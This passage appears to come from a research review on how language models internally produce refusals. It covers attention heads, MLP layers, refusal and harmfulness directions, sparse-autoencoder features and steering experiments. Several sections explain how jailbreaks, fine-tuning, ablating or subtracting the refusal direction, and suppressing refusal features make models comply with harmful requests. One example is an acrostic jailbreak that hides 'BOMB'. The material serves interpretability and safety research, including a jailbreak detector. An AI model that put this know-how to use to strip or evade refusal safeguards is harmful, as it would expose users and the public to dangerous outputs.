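Some heads may mainly trigger later ones. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) argues that a "gate" head in the middle layers triggers later "amplifier" heads, which strengthen the signal. The experiments used 120 pairs of sensitive and matched control prompts. The sensitive prompts for Qwen3-8B were about political topics that Chinese models censor, and those for Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B were harmful requests.

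In Qwen3-8B, Frank first ranked all 1,152 heads by their direct contribution to refusing words. He then weakened a direction associated with sensitive content in the outputs of candidate heads, and measured how much more likely this made the normal answer, meaning the one the model gives to the control prompt. Frank took the ten heads with the largest effect and swapped their outputs between the paired sensitive and control prompts. One head in layer 17 stood out. Its output from the sensitive prompt made the normal answer less likely on the control prompt, and the reverse swap made that answer more likely on the sensitive prompt. The head ranked only 292nd by contribution to refusing words, so a ranking like the one in *JailbreakLens* would have missed it.

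The attention patterns are consistent with a relay. The gate attends to the sensitive word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts. The amplifiers, mostly in layers 22 and 23, attend mainly to formatting tokens rather than to the content of the request. They may be reading a signal that the gate has already moved to those tokens.

Frank tested this by setting the gate's output to zero and measuring what the later heads then contributed to refusing words.

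| Model | Layer of the gate | Share of the gap closed by swapping the gate's output (sensitive prompt / control prompt) | Later heads that contributed less without the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 1.13% / 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% / 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 8.45% / 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The gap here is the difference between the two prompts in how likely the model is to give the normal answer. The gate has little effect on this gap, and the later heads don't all depend on the gate in the same way. In each model, one of the tested heads contributed more after the gate was removed. In Phi-4-mini, this was the head Frank identifies as the top amplifier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it amplifies the gate's signal. The increase looks more like the self-repair described earlier.

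Frank also compared the gate with random heads on 20 prompt pairs in Qwen3-8B. Removing the gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing each of ten random heads at similar depth individually reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most. The gate had a larger effect than any of these random heads, but only by a small margin over the strongest.

The Qwen3-8B experiment may also be weak evidence about refusal of harmful requests, because the model refused only 9 of the 120 political prompts and answered most of the rest in other ways, such as evasively or with a slanted account. In this model, the gate may steer responses away from direct answers in general. Phi-4-mini is a better test because it normally refuses the harmful prompts, but removing its gate alone left 32 of 33 refusals in place. The word "gate" therefore implies more control than the evidence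 supports. Frank also describes the gate as a trigger within a distributed process, not a self-contained switch. Searches in nine more models, of up to 72 billion parameters, found candidate heads with effects of 1.0 to 4.7%, but did not test whether later heads depend on them.

### How well established is the role of the MLP layers?

Two of these studies estimate how much of the total writing comes from MLP layers:

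| Study | Model | What was measured | MLP share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reblitz-Richardson | OLMo-3-7B | Writing at the last template token | 38% |
| Reblitz-Richardson | Llama-3.1-8B | Writing at the last template token | 30% |
| Frank | Qwen3-8B, varied political prompts | Contribution to refusing words | About 23% |
| Frank | Qwen3-8B, prompts on a single topic | Contribution to refusing words | About 61% |

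The MLP share is substantial in every row, but it depends heavily on the prompts. In Qwen3-8B it nearly tripled when all the prompts concerned one topic. Tan found that in Gemma 2B the MLP layers between 6 and 12 wrote most of the difference along the refusal direction. Attention played a minor role, and some attention layers in that range reduced the difference. Siu and colleagues found the largest single writes in attention blocks, including in Gemma-2-2B, a later model from the same family. The balance between heads and MLP layers probably varies from model to model.

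Weng and colleagues have the broadest evidence that attention heads and MLP layers play different roles, from 18 pairs of base and chat models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of each attention block or MLP layer. On average across layers, probes on attention outputs classified prompts better than probes on MLP outputs in all 36 models, with the largest advantage in early layers. Adding the attention output to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate there, whereas adding the MLP output made almost no difference or slightly reduced the separation. This is what we would expect if heads bring in the information and MLP layers rework what is already there.

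In all 18 chat models, MLP layers also contributed more than attention to refusing words on harmful prompts relative to harmless ones. This suggests that attention detects harm and MLP layers write the refusing words, but the MLP layers may not write the refusal direction itself. Their largest contributions were near the end of the network, well after the middle layers where Siu and colleagues measured the direction, so many of those late MLP layers are probably reading the direction and turning it into words.

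It is also unclear whether MLP layers amplify the refusal direction, meaning that they write more of it because their input already contains some. They could also convert other information about the request, which heads wrote along different directions, into the refusal direction. The shares above would be the same in either case. To separate the two effects, a researcher could remove only r̂ from an MLP layer's input and measure how much of the direction the layer then writes. If the amount fell from 0.5 units to 0.1, amplification would account for 0.4 units and other information for the remaining 0.1.

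Weng and colleagues found that resetting later MLP outputs removed much of the effect of patching attention. This is good evidence that the MLP layers depend on attention's output, but it doesn't show which part they use, because the patch replaced the whole output, which contains much besides the refusal direction. Frank's swaps also showed large MLP effects in Qwen3-8B, some larger than the gate's, but didn't identify the features behind them.

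### Does chat training create the writers?

Base models, which are trained only to predict text, also refuse some harmful instructions, although many researchers assumed that models learn to refuse only in chat training. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues tested three base models on 100 harmful instructions in *Base LLMs refuse too* (2024). The base models refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the matching chat models. Both refused only 3% of harmless instructions.

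Kissane and colleagues then tested whether the base models use the same direction. For Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the base model's activations raised refusal of harmful requests above 88%, and removing it almost eliminated refusal. The removal result is stronger evidence because removal has no strength to tune. When adding a direction, researchers can adjust its strength until the model's behavior changes, so even a direction that overlaps only slightly with the right one may work. They conclude that chat training strengthened a mechanism that these two models already had.

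LLaMA 1 7B differed from the other two models. Its web training data predates ChatGPT's release in November 2022, whereas the other two may have learned from ChatGPT refusals copied onto the web. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but in short, blunt sentences or by claiming not to understand, and removing the direction did not stop these refusals. In Vicuna, the chat model built on it, removing Vicuna's own direction stopped refusals but removing the base model's direction did not, so chat training seems to have added something new.

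ChatGPT text probably isn't the only cause of refusal in base models. In a check reported in the comments on the post, Pythia-12B, which also learned from older data, refused 13% of harmful requests. When given an introduction describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though many of these replies only claimed incompetence. A base model may predict a refusal just because a polite assistant would plausibly reply that way. Newer base models are also harder to interpret, since their developers may filter the training data or add synthetic text, which makes base models less distinct from chat models.

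Reblitz-Richardson's results for OLMo-3 suggest that the chat model's refusal direction is mostly new rather than inherited from the base model. The direction that separates refused from answered requests in the chat model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction from the same contrast in the base model. Identical directions would score 1, and suitably matched random directions rarely exceeded 0.070. The base model therefore has a weak precursor, but it accounts for only about 2.4% of the chat direction's squared length. Noise can't explain the low similarity, because both directions were almost perfectly reproducible across different halves of the prompts. The similarity also did not grow over 13 checkpoints late in pretraining.

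This is hard to reconcile with the results for Qwen and Gemma. OLMo-3 also postdates ChatGPT, so the age of the training data probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The methods differ too. Kissane and colleagues tested whether a direction had the same effect in both models, while Reblitz-Richardson measured the angle between two directions. Removing the chat direction from OLMo-3's base model would be a more direct comparison.

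None of these experiments identifies the components that write the direction in a base model. Different heads could write the same direction in a base and a chat model, or the same heads could write a new direction after chat training. Weng and colleagues come closer by comparing the same layers before and after chat training. Their probes could already detect harmfulness in the base models, and chat training did not systematically improve detection. Nguyen and colleagues treat effects in the earliest layers as harmfulness concepts inherited from pretraining, and left those layers out of their search for components that carry out refusal.

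From base to chat model, the MLP layers' net contribution to refusing words on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones, rose in all 18 pairs, while that of attention rose in only 12. Weng and colleagues also compared the MLP layers' effect on refusing words with their effect on matched sets of unrelated words. The ratio was 1.10 in base models, so refusing words barely stood out, and 4.20 in chat models. The chat models' inputs included a chat template that the base models' inputs lacked, but the MLP contribution also rose in all six pairs that Weng and colleagues retested on identical inputs. Chat training therefore seems to have created most of the MLP layers' bias toward refusing words, even if the layers already responded to harmful content.

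Pretraining may matter more for the attention heads. He and colleagues found that the most important refusal and compliance heads were in the same places in Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B v1.5, and also in the 13-billion-parameter versions. Different teams trained these chat models from the same Llama 2 base models, so the shared locations probably come from the base. The heads may have already promoted refusal in the base models, or they may have had nothing to do with refusal until both teams' chat training adapted them because they were the easiest to adapt. Scoring the same heads in the Llama 2 base models would help to distinguish these possibilities.

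## What do the writing components respond to?

A head that writes the refusal direction when a user asks how to build a bomb could be responding to the word "bomb", to the harm in the request, or to earlier components that have already settled on a refusal. Comparing refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones can't tell these apart, because all three change at once. The informative cases are harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Suppose a component writes 2.0 units of the direction on refused harmful requests and 0.2 on answered harmless ones. What it writes in the other two cases depends on what it responds to:

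| Request | Model's reply | Component that responds to harm | Component that responds to a decision to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Harmful | Answer | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Harmless | Answer | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The usual procedure for finding r compares only the top and bottom rows, where both components write the same amounts.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

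Zhao and colleagues used all four kinds of request in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the instruction and at the last template token before the reply. Both positions can draw on the whole instruction, but the template tokens evidently contribute to refusal, since models refused far less often without them.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the cluster of refused harmful requests or the cluster of answered harmless ones. At the last instruction token, the answered harmful requests were closer to the refused harmful ones, and the refused harmless requests were closer to the answered harmless ones, so requests were grouped by harmfulness. At the last template token, both kinds were closer to the other cluster, so requests were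 grouped by whether the model refused them.

The result at the template token is unsurprising, because the model is about to write its first word there. The result at the instruction token is more informative, because it means a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. It also suggests that heads may bring information about harm to the template tokens, where heads and MLP layers turn it into the refusal direction. r would then mostly reflect refusal, because it comes from a template token.

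The difference between the two clusters at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. This supports a distinction between harmfulness and refusal less than it seems to, because a model could store the same information along different directions at different positions. Reblitz-Richardson found that the similarity was also low, at 0.16, in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, again with refusal measured further downstream.

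*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that in every layer of a multilingual model, the change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to that layer's harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. Harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart at layer 9, whereas the change that accompanied refusal kept growing, from a length of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Part of that growth may just reflect the residual stream getting longer with depth, which wouldn't affect the cosines.

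### Steering tests that separate the two

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a harmless request makes a model refuse, so refusal rates alone can't show that the two directions mean different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which the two should lead to opposite answers. They followed the user's request with a question asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

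| Request | Normal answer | Change to the activations | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The last row is the strongest evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harm. If it did, adding more of it should have made "Certainly" even more likely for the bomb prompt.

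It is less clear from the test what the refusal direction does represent, because "No" is both the answer for a harmless request and a word that can express refusal. A commenter on the write-up objected that answering "No" isn't declining to answer. The authors replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly producing words that mean refusal. They added that when the prompt doesn't ask for either word, the steered model may ignore the question and decline, or it may still answer with something like "No".

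Reblitz-Richardson repeated the harmfulness half of the test, with mixed results. Adding a harm direction flipped 33% of Qwen2.5-14B's judgments and, in the first test, 23% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But when the Llama test was rerun and included a random direction of the same strength as a control, the harm direction flipped no judgments and pushed replies toward "safe". In that study, only the Qwen result supports the causal claim.

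If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack could suppress refusal without hiding the harm. Zhao and colleagues found this for some jailbreaks, prompts meant to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Activations at the template token moved to the side of requests the model answers, but activations at the instruction token stayed clearly on the harmful side. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed how it represented their harmfulness.

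Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector that classifies requests by the harmfulness representation alone. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of jailbreaks that use persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, caught 17.8%. Some attacks may interfere earlier, though. *HARC* (2026), which describes a training method that ties the two directions together, reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to reply.

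### From harm features to refusal features

If the writing components respond to harm, weakening the representation of harm should also weaken refusal. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They searched for relevant sparse-autoencoder features in the residual stream as follows:

1. In each layer, take the ten features whose directions are most similar to the refusal direction.
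2. Use attribution patching to estimate how much each feature affects refusal, and keep the top 20 overall.
3. Repeat this for seven categories of harmful request.

Yeo and colleagues found 7 features in Gemma and 10 in Llama that appeared in every category. They called these refusal features and the rest harm features. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness directions vary between categories of harm while refusal directions are more consistent.

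Yeo and colleagues then multiplied the features' activations by a negative number, which reverses their sign. Doing this to the refusal features made the models comply with harmful requests much more often than doing it to the harm features. In Llama, changing only the harm features had very little effect. The refusal features were frozen at their original values in that experiment, so the harm features could only act by a route that bypassed them. The weak effect therefore suggests that in Llama, harm features influence refusal mostly through the refusal features.

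The next experiment left the refusal features free to respond. Yeo and colleagues multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured

suppression = (original refusal activation − new refusal activation) / original refusal activation

at the template tokens, where the refusal features were most active. Suppression was 0.48 in Gemma and 0.51 in Llama. Changing random sets of features, each 100 times larger than the set of harm features, gave only 0.05 and 0.19. The probability that the reply began with "I", as these models' refusals often do, fell by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

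This is good evidence that the chosen harm features are upstream of refusal. But about half of the refusal activation remained, so the refusal features must also respond to something else, perhaps to harm features that the search missed. Multiplying by −3 is also a drastic change that may disrupt the model in other ways. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025), another study of refusal features, makes a milder change by setting the chosen features to zero.

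The label "harm feature" may also be inaccurate, because a feature that appears only for requests about drugs could represent the topic of drugs, whether or not the request is harmful. Yeo and colleagues considered only features that resemble the refusal direction, so they would have missed any representation of harm perpendicular to it, like the one Zhao and colleagues describe.

Yeo and colleagues also compared disguised harmful requests with versions that GPT-4o had rewritten to state the harm openly. For successful jailbreaks, they kept only those whose open version the model refused. The table shows how much lower the features' activations were on the disguised version:

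| Model | Jailbreak | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Succeeded | 73% lower | 49% lower |
| Gemma-2-2B | Failed | 18% lower | 30% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Succeeded | 40% lower | 10% lower |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Failed | 10% lower | 5% lower |

In Llama, successful jailbreaks reduced refusal features far more than harm features, which fits Zhao and colleagues' account well. In Gemma, harm features also fell, but mainly at the final template tokens. The harm information at the words of the request may therefore have stayed largely intact, with less of it reaching the tokens where the model forms its refusal.

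Neither group tested individual heads or MLP layers. Yeo and colleagues' results show that harm influences refusal, but we can only infer that the heads and MLP layers identified earlier connect the two.

### One refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Attribution graphs can follow this influence through many small steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used them to trace the first word of a refusal by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku back through a replacement network with 30 million features.

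One of their prompts was "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia". Haiku refuses, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it will write an advertisement for either substance alone. Refusing therefore requires the model to combine two harmless words. According to the graph, this happens as follows:

1. The words "bleach", "ammonia" and "cleaning" activate features for those words.
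2. These activate features for the dangers of mixing cleaning chemicals.
3. Together with features that recognize a conversation between a human and an assistant, the danger features activate features for harmful requests.
4. The harmful-request features activate features for an assistant refusing.
5. The refusal features activate features that promote "I", the first word of Haiku's usual refusal.

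In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues tested this chain by suppressing groups of features in the original model. Suppressing the danger features made Haiku write the advertisement. Suppressing the harmful-request features also prevented an immediate refusal, but the reply read more like a public safety announcement. The model still had information about the danger, but that information no longer led to a refusal. This supports the view that recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps.

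A second case tested whether the word "bomb" alone is enough to activate the harmful-request features. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for "bomb" and "make" combine into features for making a bomb, which activate the harmful-request features. In a jailbreak that hides the word in the initials of other words, Haiku spells out "BOMB" and starts to give instructions before it refuses. At the word "BOMB", the two most plausible harm or refusal features that Lindsey and colleagues could find reached only about 30% and 10% of their activation on the direct request.

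Lindsey and colleagues found that strongly activating a feature for making a bomb at that point could cause an immediate refusal. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal to 6% at most, at any strength they tried. In this case, refusal evidently depended on what the user wanted to do with the bomb as well as on the topic.

But Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary findings, describes a counterexample. Haiku refused to explain how to detect a bomb when the prompt spelled "bomb" with spaces between the letters, though it answers when the word is written normally. The graph for a similar prompt contained no features specific to making a bomb, and tracing back from the harmful-request features led mostly to uninterpretable error terms. Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey, who wrote up the finding, speculate that the spacing resembles jailbreaks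 from training, but they found no direct evidence for this.

Haiku can also refuse for reasons other than harm. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it which sport Michael Batkin plays, using a name they had made up, it apologized and said that it didn't know. The features behind this reply respond to the chat format, so they are active by default, and features for familiar people and topics suppress them. Lindsey and colleagues did not measure the refusal direction in Haiku, so it is unclear whether these features or the ones in the bleach example contribute to it.

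It is hard to say how much of a model's behavior such graphs capture. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs show only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports a reconstruction error of 21.7% for Haiku's replacement network. In a smaller, 18-layer model, the replacement network predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Researchers then remove about 90% of a graph's nodes to make it readable, which typically reduces the behavior it explains by another 20%.

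The graphs also can't show why any head attended to the word "ammonia", because they hold attention patterns fixed. This leaves a serious gap in explaining what makes an attention head write the refusal direction.

Lindsey and colleagues also looked for connections that hold across prompts. Features for specific harms, such as blackmail or assassination, mostly respond to ordinary text like the text used in pretraining. They feed into general features for harmful requests, which mostly respond to chat conversations. Replacement networks trained only on pretraining data had very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn about many kinds of harm in pretraining, and that chat training then connects them to refusal.

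This agrees with Weng and colleagues' finding that probes could already detect harmful prompts in base models. *Harmfulness directions in OLMo* offers some further support. Harmfulness directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect when added to the final chat model. Directions from any stage after pretraining had a much larger effect, so chat training seems to change how the model represents or uses harmfulness, as well as connecting it to refusal.

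### Does the refusal direction mix several things?

A rival reading is that r doesn't represent any one thing. The harmful prompts are typically about weapons, drugs or hacking, and the harmless ones about recipes or homework. The two sets therefore differ in topic and wording as well as in harm and in the model's response, and the difference in means includes all of this:

r = topic and wording + harm + refusal

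*On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) found that this difference was about ten times shorter when the harmful and harmless prompts shared a topic, which suggests that most of its length comes from topic. The addition and removal tests described earlier can work even if most of r reflects topic, because the topic part may have little effect on refusal.

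Sparse features still leave harm and refusal confounded if the prompts stay the same. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scores features by how much more often they are active on refused harmful requests than on answered harmless ones. It leaves out jailbreaks and harmless requests that the model refused, to avoid cases where the model behaves abnormally. Those cases could show whether a feature responds to harm or to refusal.

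A different contrast can give a very different direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared refusals with wrong answers, so the two sets were not distinguished by harm. Its direction consisted mostly of stylistic features, such as hedging, official language, politeness and apology. Only one feature wrote the usual opening word of a refusal, and that word accounted for the direction's causal effect.

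Matching the prompts on topic and wording removes much of that part of r. Zhao and colleagues' mismatched requests separate harm from refusal. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* reports a preregistered test that varied harm and alarming words independently in Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 120 prompts of each kind. The model refused 100% of harmful prompts, with or without alarming words, and a harm probe scored the harmful prompts without alarming words at 0.98. The model also refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words, although the probe scored them at only 0.23.

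Harm was therefore enough for refusal in this model, while alarming words mainly caused it to refuse harmless requests. But because the model refused every harmful prompt, the test couldn't detect whether alarming words made refusal of those prompts more likely. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) found such an effect in Qwen3.5 models. Replacing a trigger word in harmful prompts the models had refused lowered explicit refusals by 20 percentage points in the 2-billion-parameter model and by 8 points in the 27-billion one. On a second set of prompts, the effect in the largest model was 24 points, so larger models aren't consistently less sensitive to wording. The new replies to the first set were hardly more harmful than the old ones, which suggests that many avoided the harmful part of the request without openly refusing.

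*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* also withdraws an earlier finding that the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in deep layers. Harmless prompts that the model refused because of alarming words had made the two directions look more separate than they were. Zhao and colleagues' low cosine could have the same cause if their refused harmless requests contained many such words. Their steering results are harder to explain this way, because the two directions had opposite effects on the same request.

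The mixture also affects which components appear to write the refusal direction. Siu and colleagues measured each component's share of r using harmful prompts and ordinary instructions that were not matched on topic. A head that only copies the topic of a request to the template tokens could therefore have a large share without contributing to refusal. Measuring what each component writes along r̂ in all four cases in the first table would identify such a head if the topics were the same in each case.

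## How do later layers turn the direction into refusal text?

By the middle layers, the residual stream at the template tokens contains more of the refusal direction on harmful requests than on harmless ones. For the model to refuse, that difference has to lead to higher scores for words such as "I" or "Sorry" after the last layer. The direction can do this directly, by staying in the stream until the end and raising those scores when the model multiplies the stream by the unembedding matrix. It can also do this indirectly, if later heads and MLP layers read it and write something else that raises the scores.

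Refusal words become prominent only in later layers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. In 17 refusals that began "I'm sorry, but I", "sorry" was never the top-ranked token at layer 18, but it ranked first in 14 at layer 22 and in all 17 at layer 23. An indirect route from the refusal direction to these words would produce this late rise, but the logit lens doesn't identify causes, and "sorry" could also move up because competing words move down.

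### The direct route

The direct route is easy to measure, since it involves only the final normalization and one matrix multiplication:

direct effect on a token's logit = (amount of r̂ in the final stream / S) × (r̂ · unembedding vector of the token)

Here S is the scale of the final normalization, and the unembedding vectors include that normalization's fixed weights. Suppose the final stream contains 10 units of r̂, S is 4, and r̂ has a dot product of 0.3 with the vector for "I" and 0.1 with the vector for "Sure". The direct route then widens the gap between the two logits by 10/4 × 0.2 = 0.5. If removing the direction from the whole network narrows the gap by 5 and S doesn't change, the other 4.5 must come from later components that read the direction.

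Tan compared the refusal direction of Gemma 2B with the unembedding vector of every token. The largest cosine similarity was about 0.06 in absolute value. This is no more than chance would produce among 256,000 tokens, since unrelated directions in this model's 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tan also measured how much of the refusal direction lies along directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. A large component along one of these still lengthens the stream, which raises S and shrinks every logit. About 10% of the refusal direction's length lay in the 20 directions with the least direct effect, the same as for a random vector.

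In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) also found no recognizable refusal words when they projected Llama 3.2 3B's difference in means through the unembedding. So the direct route seems to explain little about how these two models produce refusal text.

The answer may depend on how researchers find the direction. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* trained a probe on "I don't know" replies and wrong answers, and took its direction from the probe. The ten tokens this direction promoted most were all versions of "as", a common first word in the "I don't know" replies, and the next was "there", the second most common first word. The difference in means from the same data gave a different direction, which also reflected topic. It is unknown whether the probe's direction is related to refusing harmful requests, but it shows that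 a model can have a direction that acts almost directly on the first word of a reply.

### Hiding the direction from later components

Researchers can measure the indirect route by using directional ablation to remove r̂ from the inputs of chosen later components while leaving it in the residual stream. The fall in refusal evidence shows how much of that evidence depended on those components reading r̂. Removing r̂ from the inputs of every later component leaves only the direct route.

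Removing the direction from the stream once may not keep it out, because later components can write it again. When Tan removed it at layer 5 of Gemma 2B, it returned to nearly its original amount. Setting the amount to zero also changes the stream more than replacing a harmful request with a harmless one does. At layer 10, the stream at the last token contained about 11 units of the direction on Tan's harmful prompts and about 4 on the harmless ones, so a more realistic test would leave about 4 units in the component's input.

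Tan set the amount of the direction at layer 10 to different values between 0 and 12, without hiding it from individual components. The logit of "I", relative to the average of all other tokens, rose roughly in a straight line with the amount, and clear refusals began at about 6 units. Later layers in this model therefore respond gradually to the direction over its normal range, even though the reply switches from an answer to a refusal. But harmful and harmless prompts still received different scores when the amounts were equal. Later layers may also use other information in the stream, or, as Tan guessed, they may partly restore the original amount.

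Tan had less success finding the components responsible. Many components, including late attention blocks, raised the logit of "I". This conflicts with the earlier patching result that only the MLP layers mattered late in the network. The MLP layers may have compensated for the missing attention outputs, but Tan could not explain the conflict.

### What reads an added refusal vector?

The most detailed evidence on how later layers read the refusal direction comes from steering, in which researchers add or subtract a refusal vector. Cheng and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B (with reasoning mode off) by adding the difference in means to the residual stream at one layer, or subtracting it, at every token of the prompt and reply. Adding it made the models refuse 97 to 100% of harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with 80 to 85% of harmful ones.

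To separate reading through the heads' QK circuits from reading through their OV circuits, Cheng and colleagues ran the model twice for every token it generated:

1. Run the model on the text so far without the vector, and save every head's attention weights.
2. Run it on the same text with the vector, but use the saved attention weights.
3. Add the token that the second run predicts, and repeat.

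The vector can then change what the heads copy but not where they attend. Cheng and colleagues tested the OV circuit in the same way, by freezing the heads' value vectors, which hold the information a head can copy from each position. Freezing the values blocks both the vector's direct effect on the OV circuit and any effect that reaches it through earlier layers. In two narrower tests, they removed only the vector itself, from the heads' value inputs in one test and from the MLP layers' inputs in the other.

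The table shows how much of the steering effect each intervention removed, in percentage points. The number before the slash is for harmless requests with the vector added, and the number after it is for harmful requests with the vector subtracted.

| Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze attention weights (QK) | 3 / 6 | 11 / 15 | 5 / 13 | 8.8 |
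| Freeze values (OV) | 57 / 74 | 96 / 60 | 47 / 50 | 64.0 |
| Hide the vector from value inputs | 35 / 60 | 86 / 38 | 17 / 46 | 47.0 |
| Hide the vector from MLP inputs | 29 / 23 | 50 / 76 | 60 / 33 | 45.2 |

Freezing the attention weights weakened steering only slightly, but freezing the values weakened it a lot. Hiding the vector from the value inputs accounted for nearly three quarters of the loss from freezing the values, so the heads mostly read the vector itself rather than changes that earlier layers had made in response to it.

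On average, the MLP layers mattered about as much as the value inputs, but the balance varied between models. On harmful requests, removing the vector from the MLP layers' inputs caused a drop of 76 points in Llama but only 23 in Gemma. The drops for MLP layers and value inputs overlap because MLP layers read what attention heads have written, so adding them up can't show how much of the effect belongs to each kind of component.

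Cheng and colleagues also estimated the importance of every connection between components after the steering layer. Among the most important connections, 50 to 56% led into MLP layers and 16 to 32% into attention values. At most 8% led into queries and keys, the two inputs to the QK circuit, although roughly 70 to 80% of all possible connections lead there. The rest led into the output matrix, including a third of the top connections in Gemma. These percentages include connections from heads and MLP layers that had already processed the vector, so they do not measure the direct route alone.

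### From the vector to words

Because the OV circuit is a fixed matrix, Cheng and colleagues could calculate what each head writes when it reads the vector s:

head's response to s = scale × (OV matrix applied to s)

The prompt affects only the scale of a head's response, so the response has a fixed direction that can be translated into words with the unembedding. In Gemma, the response of one head in layer 16 translated to words such as "prohibition" and "forbidding", and that of a head in layer 23 to "wouldn", "don" and "isn", the beginnings of negative contractions. Responses translated to refusal-related words even for vectors that showed no connection to refusal when projected directly through the unembedding. Some heads therefore convert a vector with no clear meaning in words into one that promotes words a refusal needs.

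These translations are suggestive, but Cheng and colleagues chose the words from each head's top 20, and some of the full lists are much less coherent. The list for one head in layer 17 includes "never" and "malignant" among mostly unrelated fragments in several languages. Another head in the same layer worked against steering. Its response translated to harm-related words only after the researchers reversed its sign, so the head seems to remove those concepts when the vector is added.

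The components that read the difference-in-means vector also seem to read steering vectors found in other ways. In Gemma and Llama, Cheng and colleagues trained two other vectors, one on replies that showed the desired behavior and one on pairs of desired and undesired replies. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but the connections that mattered for each overlapped by about 90% or more. The connections found for one vector also recovered most of the effect of the others, while randomly chosen sets twice as large recovered less than 10%. Steering with any of these vectors probably relies on a pathway that the model already has.

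### Why the attention result may not carry over

Part of the frozen-attention result follows from how researchers apply the vector. A head's attention weights at each position add up to 1. So if every position contains the same vector, the head copies the same amount of it wherever it attends, apart from differences in normalization, and freezing the attention weights can't change that amount.

In an ordinary request, the amount of the refusal direction r̂ varies across token positions. Suppose that a head turns each unit of r̂ it copies into half a unit of a direction that promotes "sorry". If a researcher adds 4 units of r̂ at every position, the head writes 2 units of the "sorry" direction whatever its attention weights are. If the model has instead written 4 units of r̂ at one template token and none elsewhere, the head writes 2 units only if it attends entirely to that token. With an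 attention weight of 0.25 on the token, it writes 0.5 units. The head reads r̂ through its OV circuit in both cases, but in the second case its QK circuit determines how much r̂ the OV circuit receives.

Adding the same vector at every position also weakens its effect on the attention weights. It shifts the keys at all positions alike, and adding the same amount to every position's attention score leaves the weights unchanged. The effect doesn't cancel exactly, because the models normalize each position separately and encode positions in the keys. The vector can still affect the weights through the queries, since a changed query can match some keys better than others.

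*Don't Lose Focus* (2026) steered the queries themselves and found that stronger steering more often moved attention away from important tokens. Steering queries targets attention directly, so it should affect the attention weights more than adding a vector to the residual stream does. Still, the 8.8-point drop is best understood as the effect of freezing attention for one steering method at one strength. To learn how much the QK circuit matters for ordinary refusals, researchers would have to freeze attention while changing r̂ only at the positions where the model normally writes it.

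### Do the same components read the natural signal?

The table's results for harmful requests offer some evidence that both heads and MLP layers respond to the direction at about its normal strength. On these requests, subtracting the vector removes roughly the amount of the direction that harmful requests normally add. Hiding the subtraction from the value inputs restores the original amount for the heads, but not for the MLP layers or the output. This cut compliance with harmful requests from 80% to 20% in Gemma, from 85% to 47% in Llama, and from 83% to 37% in Qwen. Restoring the original amount for the MLP layers instead cut compliance to 57%, 9% and 50%, respectively.

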